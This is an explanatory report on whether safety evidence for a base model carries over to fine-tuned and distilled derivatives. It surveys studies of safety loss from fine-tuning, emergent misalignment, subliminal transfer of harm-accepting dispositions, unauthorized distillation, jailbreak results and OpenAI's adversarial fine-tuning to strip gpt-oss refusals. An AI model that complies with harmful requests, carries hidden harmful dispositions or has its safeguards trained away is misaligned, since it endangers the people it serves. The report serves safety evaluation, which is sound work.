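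Both studies found the Russian-language version of Llama-3.2-1B, the only derivative they share, to be safer than its base. So fine-tuning by another developer can improve a model's safety, although nobody seems to have predicted the improvement in this case.

A derivative's safety score can also rise because the model has become less willing to answer in general. This happened to a derivative of Qwen3-1.7B for using software tools, which gained 18.5 points on safety while its score for accepting harmless requests fell by almost 30. If B's assistant changed in that way, it would refuse more of the dangerous requests, but also more of a doctor's ordinary questions about opioid doses.

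A derivative's description and its closeness to the base weren't good guides to its safety. One derivative of Llama-3.2-1B was trained on a content-safety dataset but lost 14.2 points. Han and Takahashi also measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, had almost exactly the same refusal direction as its base but still lost 13.5 points. B therefore can't replace safety tests with a measurement showing that its assistant is still close to A1.

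#### Repairs

All three papers also propose a remedy, so the researchers had some reason to look for cases where safety had declined. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and *NeST* used derivatives made by people outside its research team. But B should be a little careful with the averages, because they also support the case for each paper's remedy.

The repairs look promising. Wang and colleagues add a small set of extra weights, which lowered the average attack success rate to 28.4%, below its level before fine-tuning. Behrouzi and colleagues retrain only the units that respond most to harmful requests, and report a fall from 53.8% to 0.8%. Their training and test prompts did not overlap but came from the same public collection. Han and Takahashi improved safety by 8.5 points on the Llama-3.2-1B family, but the models refused slightly more harmless requests.

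SafeLoRA, an older method, restricts fine-tuning to changes that fit the model's safety training. It has done less well in independent tests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that it usually made two Llama models safer but less accurate. When Qwen-8B was trained on science questions, SafeLoRA left it less accurate and less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. B still has to test the assistant after any repair.

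### Doubts about the measurements

The same fine-tuning can give quite different results by chance. Fraser and colleagues made 150 fine-tuned versions of two open models and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls random choices such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another. This nine-point gap is about as large as the average losses in *SafeGene* and *NeST*.

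The seed matters most when B relies on somebody else's experiment. Even if A had fine-tuned A1 on B's data with B's settings and found a rise of one point, B's run could still come out several points worse. If B tests the finished assistant instead, the weights already include the effect of the seed, and only the noise of the test remains. That noise is not negligible. In two runs of the same test, one fine-tuned model first scolded a user for requesting an insult about Asian students, then wrote a xenophobic attack on the students.

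Automated judges are another source of error. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-4B's rate of harmful answers appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the model had learned to answer everything with A, B, C or D, and the judge, itself a language model, marked many of these letters as unsafe. A single letter contains no harmful information, so at least part of the rise was not a loss of safety.

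The same fault may have inflated the figures in *SafeGene*, because all four of its tasks call for short, fixed answers. One of them, the yes-or-no task, was among those that produced incoherent answers in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study. The published derivatives in *NeST* are less likely to have this problem, since most are meant for conversation.

Judges can also differ widely in how many attacks they count as successful. In *SafeGene*, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 31.7% to 42.9% after fine-tuning, according to the main judge. When Wang and colleagues had a second judge assess a sample of 2,400 answers, the rate rose from 2.3% (56 successful attacks) to 3.3% (80). The proportional increase was roughly the same under both judges. But if B had set a margin of two points, the model would have failed by far under the first judge and passed under the second. Han and Takahashi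 took the majority view of three judges, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of almost 276,000 ratings.

The choice of test questions can also change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-8B, after training on school mathematics, was safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. They also found that safety often fell during the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness stay high or keep rising. The two teams used different judges and mostly different models, and nobody has yet explained the recovery.

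#### A model that starts out like A1

Most of the models above complied with a far larger share of harmful requests than the 4% in the example of A1. Llama-8B comes closer, having given harmful answers to 5.1% of the 1,840 questions before fine-tuning. For each task, Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the version with the best accuracy, which is the one a developer would probably release. The last column below applies the stricter release rule from the previous section, which requires *d* + 1.645*σ* to be at most the margin of two points.

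| Training data | Harmful answers afterwards | Change *d* in points | *d* + 1.645*σ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 3.6% | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Multiple-choice science | 6.5% | +1.4 | 2.7 |
| School mathematics | 6.9% | +1.8 | 3.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 7.8% | +2.7 | 4.0 |

The changes are much smaller than in *NeST*. Three of the four measured changes are within the margin, but only one version passes the stricter rule. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so *σ* is probably somewhat too large. Even so, a developer in B's position could do little damage and still lack the evidence to show it, which a larger test would help provide.

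#### Fine-tuning on the original developer's servers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Fraser and colleagues used such a service to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets, and the model became safer. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own protections during or after fine-tuning, and the service's log did list a safety evaluation.

If A ran a similar service, its customers might have an excellent safety record. B could learn little from that record, because B downloaded the weights and trained them on its own machines, without whatever A adds.

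### Changes outside the subject of the training data

Besides making a model comply with more harmful requests, fine-tuning can change how it behaves when the user has asked for nothing harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to a summary by Fraser and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and the model then behaved badly in response to questions unrelated to code.

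Betley's result shows that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's conduct far beyond their topic. Developers often judge a change by its subject, so if B trains A1 only on medicine, B may retest only what the assistant does in medicine and could miss changes elsewhere. One possible reason for the wider change is that examples of bad work teach both the particular fault and a general readiness to serve the user badly. Training does not by itself limit what the model learns to the subject the developer had in mind.

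The result doesn't show that sound medical data would have the same effect. The code in the experiment was deliberately faulty, whereas B intends to use good textbooks and real consultations. But B may not know everything in its data, and a large collection of clinical conversations could contain careless or dishonest advice. Fraser and colleagues cite a separate study in which a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset made a model less safe. B's reward for sounding confident could also teach the assistant to hide its doubts, and it might keep doing so when asked about the law or its own mistakes.

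A test of refusals could miss these changes. An assistant might refuse every request in a standard set of 440 and still give a worried patient reckless advice. To find them, B has to ask ordinary questions on many subjects, including some that do not appear in its training data, and have someone examine the answers.

### What survives in B's model

**Safeguard claims.** B's assistant probably keeps some of A1's trained refusals. The fine-tuned derivatives in *NeST* still resisted 46% of the jailbreak prompts on average. But B can't claim A1's attack success rate of 4%. That rate rose in 17 of the 20 combinations in *SafeGene* and in nine of the ten published derivatives, so B should assume its own rate is higher until a test shows otherwise. B should test its assistant and A1's weights in the same session, with the same questions and judge, because a figure from A's report may come from a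 more lenient judge.

**Propensity claims** are the weakest part of the safety evidence B inherits from A. Almost all of the measurements above concern compliance with harmful requests, and they provide very little evidence about honesty or about whether a model works around its instructions. Emergent misalignment is direct evidence that narrow training can alter such tendencies. B can still use A's findings to decide what to look for. If A found that A1 sometimes invented sources under pressure, B should check whether its assistant now invents clinical trials.

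**Capability claims.** Fine-tuning usually makes a model better, sometimes much better, at the task it trains for. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama-8B's accuracy on hard science questions rose from 48% to 74%. Llama-1B's accuracy rose from 19% to 69% on simpler questions, most of which had four options. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so part of Llama-1B's gain must have come from learning to answer in the required form. This kind of gain still matters for safety. If A concluded from a low test score that A1 lacked a skill, A1 may have had more of the skill than it showed, and B's training may bring it out.

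Fine-tuning often weakens skills that its training data doesn't cover. Han and Takahashi found that scores on general knowledge and reasoning fell by an average of 13.4 points among derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and 8.5 points among those of Qwen3.5-27B. A's claim that A1 can't carry out a complex cyberattack therefore has a fair chance of remaining true of a medical assistant derived from A1. The claim is more likely to hold if A based it on tests of versions of A1 trained for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A's claim that A1 can't help someone make a pathogen is the most likely to become false, because medical textbooks cover much of the same biology.

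## What does a distilled model take over from its teacher?

C's model contains none of A's weights, so anything it takes over from A2 must come through A2's outputs. What it takes over depends on what C asks A2, how C trains its model and which base model C starts with.

### Three ways to distil a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one.

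C uses the simplest form of distillation, which needs only the text of A2's answers. Anyone with an account can collect these answers through an API, which lets other people's programs use a hosted model.

The text shows which tokens A2 picked but not how probable the alternatives were. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them at every position, which gives the student much more information per answer. C can't do this if A's API returns only text.

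In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher grades each token. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, give a common measure of the student's error. If *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* at some position in its own answer, and *q*(*v*) is the teacher's, the error at that position is

Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

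summed over the vocabulary. Say that after a harmful request the student is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", while the teacher begins with "Sure" only 1% of the time. The error is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6, and training reduces it by making "Sure" less likely. If the student begins with "Sure" anyway, the teacher also grades what comes next. The teacher's own answers would almost never contain that situation, so a student that learns only from those answers gets little practice in recovering from a bad start.

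*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a version of on-policy distillation that needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student picked. A service that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities.

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the student's developer needs | Can C do it with a text-only API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on sampled answers | Teacher | The text | Yes |
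| Matching probabilities | Usually the teacher | The teacher's probabilities at each position | No |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote | No |

A can use any of these methods to make a smaller version of A2. B can use them with A1 as the teacher, because B has A1's weights. C has only sampled answers, and it may not know which model wrote them. If A routes suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, some of C's data will come from a model other than the one C names as its reference.

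### Why refusals tend to stay behind

Suppose C asks A2 for 100,000 solutions to programming and chemistry problems, and A2 refuses 40 of them. C will probably delete the refusals as failed answers. Its model then learns how A2 solves problems but almost nothing about which requests A2 refuses.

C could begin with a student that already refuses harmful requests, but ordinary distillation can weaken those refusals, much as fine-tuning does. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three safety-trained models from larger models of the same families. They used Dolly, the collection of harmless instructions that also appears in the fine-tuning studies. Half of the training signal came from the teacher's probabilities and half from the answers in the dataset. They also trained each student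 on the dataset's answers alone, without a teacher. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Student | Before training | After distillation | After training without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

All three students became less safe, and having a safety-trained teacher gave little or no protection. Two of them were less safe with the teacher than without it. The likely reason is that the teacher answered only harmless questions, so its answers included no refusals.

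The size of the loss also depended on formatting. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out of the training text, Gemma's rate on a second set of harmful requests rose only from 16.0% to 19.2%, compared with 51.4% with the markers included. Few developers would think to mention this choice in a safety report. Leaving the markers out didn't always prevent the loss. Llama's HarmBench rate still rose to 29.8%, even though its refusal direction had barely moved. Measuring the refusal direction is therefore no better a substitute for testing here than it was for fine-tuned models.

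#### When the developer asks for safe answers

A developer can instead distil safety deliberately. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The developer discards bad answers, removes the policy text and trains the student on the remaining examples, so that the student learns to reason about the policy without being shown it.

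In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tried this with seven teachers and six students. It made the students safer, but some improved much more than others. An automated attack that keeps rephrasing its request succeeded 68% of the time against the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B and 18% of the time after deliberative alignment. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but did not reliably produce safer students. C therefore can't estimate its model's safety from A2's score, even if it deliberately collects A2's refusals.

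The students' unsafe answers seem to come largely from their own base models. Pathmanathan and Huang had each student write eight answers to a request and kept the one whose internal activity least resembled the base model's. This cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove where the unsafe answers come from, but C has a reason to test its base model as well, which A has never seen and A's evidence doesn't cover.

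### Does distilled safety last?

Two models that refuse equally well can respond very differently to further training. Shang and colleagues studied this with SafeLM-1.7B, a small model. Its developers had built safety into its pre-training by rewriting risky web pages as safer text and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles.

Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as the teacher for SmolLM2-1.7B, a sibling model without this special pre-training, and for two larger Llama models. Every model also received conventional safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics, as a later developer might, and measured the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests.

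| Model | Safety method | Before later fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B (the teacher's family) | Safety in pre-training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Conventional training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Matching probabilities on the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | On-policy distillation | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Conventional training only | 0.6% | 18.7% |
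| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Conventional training only | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy distillation | 0.4% | 11.9% |

The student that matched probabilities on the teacher's text at first looked about as safe as its teacher, with a rate of 0.3% against the teacher's 0.2%. After one pass through the mathematics data, the student's rate was 15.5% and the teacher's was 0.8%. A similarity test at the time of release would not have revealed this difference. This matters if C publishes its weights, because another developer could then fine-tune C's model believing it is as robust as A2.

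On-policy distillation preserved more of the teacher's robustness, though it preserved less in the Llama models, which come from a different family and use a different tokenizer. C can't use this method because its API returns only text. The method C can use gives the student less information than matching probabilities on the teacher's text, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve more robustness.

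Shang and colleagues used only one teacher and took their prompts from its safety pre-training, which an outsider would rarely have. The student's advantage over conventional training also disappeared when harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data.

They also found that a model can lose some of its knowledge by imitating a teacher that lacks it. They used a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pre-training data, and trained Zephyr-7B, a more knowledgeable model, to imitate it on that subject. Zephyr then scored 31.3% on a test of hazardous biology, and 32.0% after further training in mathematics. A conventional method for removing knowledge gave a lower score at first (28.1%), but the score rose to 36.3% after the further training. However, this transfer was deliberate. The further training also contained no biology, so the results don't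 show that the knowledge would stay suppressed if someone tried to restore it.

#### The original model as a teacher for its derivative

B can use A1 to repair its own assistant. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, tested this kind of repair on models they had fine-tuned on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. They trained each fine-tuned model to match the original model's probabilities on harmful requests and its own pre-repair probabilities on the task. In its usual chat format, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B answered 62.1% of harmful requests before the repair and 2.4% after it, close to the original's 1.7%. The model also kept its new skill.

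Without the usual chat markers, the same repair reduced the rate from 61.9% to 20.1%. The original's rate in that format was 18.6%, so the repair restored the teacher's weakness as well as its refusals. B would need to know how A1 behaves in every format B's customers might use.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The students discussed so far learned a behaviour from answers that visibly contained it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

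*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

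Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let *θ* be the shared starting weights, and let *d* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on the number task shift by about *Jd*, where *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at *θ* and takes one small step of size *η* to reduce its squared error against those outputs changes its weights by

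*η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is *η*‖*Jd*‖², which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and this can transfer the trait. The guarantee doesn't hold if the student has a different base, because its weights respond differently and don't correspond one to one with the teacher's. It also covers only a single step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, whereas real training takes many.

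#### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Starting from the same weights as the teacher helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number experiments on small models. They counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student had.

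| Teacher and student (Pythia models, except the last row) | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

With on-policy distillation, using the same model as teacher and student no longer consistently helped traits pass. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The models were small or had no chat training, and the traits were harmless tastes in animals, trees and colours, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a tendency to deceive would pass between commercial models.

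Nief and colleagues regard the effect as fragile. They trained a student with a particular standing instruction, and it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with that instruction but in 13% without it, not far above the 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA, but its strength clearly depends on details that developers seldom report.

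#### Correct answers can carry a disposition

Developers rarely use lists of numbers to distil a model. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used data much closer to C's. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained models from three other lines on these answers, then tested them on management decisions in which reaching a target would put people at risk.

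The students' choices followed their teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The two teachers differed by about 31 points, so most of that difference passed to the students through correct answers to questions unrelated to safety.

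About 2% of the tokens, those where the two teachers would have chosen different words, carried part of the signal. Ignoring those tokens in training narrowed the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Tang and Yen also tried two kinds of later safety training. Fine-tuning on safety examples made students less cautious, while preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made them more cautious. Even then, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified Qwen3-32B.

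Ordinary refusal tests would not have revealed the problem. The two teachers complied with 5.0% and 5.5% of harmful requests on HarmBench, and their students showed no consistent difference on such tests either. C therefore could not infer anything about the disposition its own model is about to acquire from the fact that A2 refuses 95% of harmful requests.

Tang and Yen deliberately made their teachers different, and natural differences between commercial models may be smaller. The effect was also weaker with a Mistral teacher, and almost absent when Granite learned from that teacher. The experiment shows that a disposition can pass from one model family to another through ordinary training data, but not how often this happens in practice.

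#### A's own small model and C's model

If A distils A2 into a smaller model, it may well start from weights derived from A2's, since this often improves the result. Subliminal transfer from sampled data is strongest under these conditions, so clean training data would be weak evidence that the small model is free of A2's faults. But only A has the documents it used to train A2, and these can affect how much is transferred. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed them.

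Because C starts from a different base model and trains on sampled text, it has much less reason to worry about inheriting a disposition through unrelated numbers. The larger risk for C is that A2's ordinary answers carry a disposition that C doesn't know about and can't look up. C can delete every refusal and every dangerous passage from its data and still have this problem. It has to test how its finished model makes decisions, including when no user has asked for anything harmful.

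### Distillation without the teacher's consent

C may have A's permission, but several leading developers say that competitors have distilled their models without it. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026 of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

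These are allegations by a competitor. When TechInformed covered the February accusation, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Even if the account of the 16 million exchanges is accurate, it doesn't show how many the companies used for training, or which models they trained on them.

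Independent evaluators have separately tested how safe some of these companies' models are. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that with publicly known jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests and US models in 5% to 12%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, without any filters that DeepSeek's own service might add.

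A later DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the February accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models with their outer safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

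#### Can the ability pass on without the safeguards?

The evaluation results are consistent with these companies having copied abilities without the safeguards, but they don't show that this happened, because the evaluators did not examine how the models got their abilities. The safeguards could also be weak because the companies did little safety training. CAISI found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2 too, although its maker, Zhipu AI, is not among the companies accused above. The model helped with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did.

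Controlled experiments provide much better evidence, because the researchers know exactly what each student model learned from. Budathoki and colleagues' student models became better at following instructions and worse at refusing harmful ones. Tang and Yen's improved at science questions without a consistent change in refusals. These results, and the fact that harmless questions seldom produce refusals, make a strong case that a student can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The students in both studies had 8 billion weights or fewer, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model the size of Kimi K3.

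A2's limits don't carry over to C's model either. SafeLM's instruction-trained version solved 5% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the SmolLM2 student that learned safety from SafeLM solved 31%, because it could use what it had learned in its own pre-training. C's model may likewise know dangerous biology that A kept out of A2's pre-training data, and training on A2's step-by-step solutions could make C's model better at using that knowledge.

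## Can the original developer test in advance for other people's changes?

A could test for other people's changes as well as its own. Before publishing A1's weights, it could make the most dangerous versions of A1 it can and measure their capabilities. If even those can't help a novice make a pathogen, B's medical assistant probably can't either, because B has less money and skill than A and isn't trying to build a weapons adviser. B could use this argument without knowing how A made A2.

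### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tested for other people's changes before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates reveal little about what a determined person could do with the weights. The researchers therefore imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss further with OpenAI's most effective methods.

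OpenAI first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. OpenAI also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third area it tracks, because the model was far from the "High" threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

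The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below "High" in both areas. If the version trained for misuse was weaker than o3, it was presumably below "High" too. In biology, the researchers also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what attackers already had.

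| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge about biological threats | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' most common answers |
| Faults in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Lower | About equal to all three | Higher |
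| Faults in unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared | No baseline |
| Simulated attacks on networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared | No baseline |

The gains in biology came partly from the loss of refusals and partly from greater skill. Training in cybersecurity made little difference. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

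Differences of a point or two mean little here. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which scored one point above o3 on the first test. OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version, shows o3 ahead on that test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points.

#### What the outside reviewers asked for

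OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory protocols, wrote a new test whose questions were not online and replaced an outdated virology test.

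OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to drop a protocol test from the threshold decision because it imperfectly reflected real laboratory work. OpenAI kept the test because no other test it had measured the same thing. Another was to estimate how much an open model could add where closed models refuse to answer. OpenAI expected to learn little from this because its closed models rarely refused the test questions.

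The third matters most for B. The reviewers wanted all the tests to use better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long tasks. OpenAI tried better scaffolding in some tests and expected it to make little difference in the rest. If OpenAI was wrong about that, the study understates what an attacker could do.

SecureBio also ran its own tests. The version of gpt-oss trained for misuse generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable and thorough than o3. The comparison with DeepSeek makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, because nobody had trained the DeepSeek model for misuse.

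#### Have other developers done the same?

Tse and colleagues say that developers should consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. It is unclear how many developers of the large open-weight models of 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, have run them. B should look for results from such tests before choosing a model to build on.

### Does the worst case found cover B?

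Let *k*(M) be model M's score on a dangerous skill. A makes several versions of A1 for misuse, and the best of them scores *K*. A therefore knows that somebody can reach *K*, but not that nobody can go higher. Strictly speaking, *K* is a lower limit on the worst case, and B wants to use it as an upper limit on its own assistant:

*k*(B) ≤ *K*.

This also assumes that B's training won't bring out more of the dangerous skill than A's deliberate effort did. Wallace and colleagues say their own effort may have fallen short because their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolding was simple. Someone could also train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the pre-training data.

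For an ordinary medical assistant, the assumption is still quite reasonable. It is less reasonable if B adds something A never tried. The gpt-oss models accept only text, and OpenAI points out that this limits their help with laboratory work that depends on seeing. If B added image input so doctors could show the assistant X-rays, it would remove that limit. B might also have unpublished laboratory records that are better training data than anything A had.

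The result can also cover derivatives of B's assistant, since those descend from A1 too. However, effort accumulates along the chain. If ten developers each spend $300,000 improving the same line of models, the last one starts from $2.7 million of other people's work. Their combined spending may exceed the budget A assumed, even if each developer's own spending does not.

#### The result ages

An attacker's tools and data improve after the study ends, partly because attackers can train on the output of newer models. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions that a forerunner of o3 had produced for hacking challenges. Neither this nor any of their other extra methods raised the score by more than four percentage points, but solutions from a better model might raise it more. None of the models in the 2025 study could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Less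 than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack in one of ten attempts.

A can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, but it can repeat the study with newer methods and publish the result, so that B would at least know whether the old conclusion still holds. A claim about A1's worst case should therefore include a date and a description of the assumed attacker.

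The comparison with other open-weight models can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Each release may add only slightly to what is already available, yet a series of releases could reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A could miss a slow decline in the same way if it compares each update only with the one before.

#### Why worst-case tests don't help much with propensities

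Almost anyone with the weights and some expertise can train a model to deceive its users, so the worst case for a propensity claim is nearly always bad. Knowing this doesn't help B estimate how honest its own assistant will be. Testing the worst case is more informative for a capability claim, because training can fail to produce the capability.

A could study propensities more usefully by fine-tuning A1 on typical data, such as medical, legal and programming data, and reporting how its honesty and refusals changed in each case. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to consider a distribution of possible variants. But safety losses vary so much between published derivatives that A's results would probably give B a wide range of possible outcomes. B could use the results to decide what to test, but would still have to run the tests.

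### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data

A could also try to make A1 safe under a wide range of changes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data and trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A weaker filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power of training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

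They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

That second result is encouraging for B, although medical textbooks are much closer to the missing knowledge than a general encyclopedia is. B's data would fall somewhere between the two experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test anything like it.

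They also point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They think good data will be harder to get than computing time, since a research team spent more than $200,000 on the dataset and tests they used. A medical publisher or a hospital may find such data easier to get.

#### Known failures of filtering

Filtered models can use dangerous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. If B connects its assistant to a search engine for medical journals, B may restore much of the information that A's filter removed.

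The measurements have limits too. The models had no chat training, and the main test of dangerous knowledge was multiple-choice with four options. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. Teaching the filtered models false information about biological threats often raised their scores.

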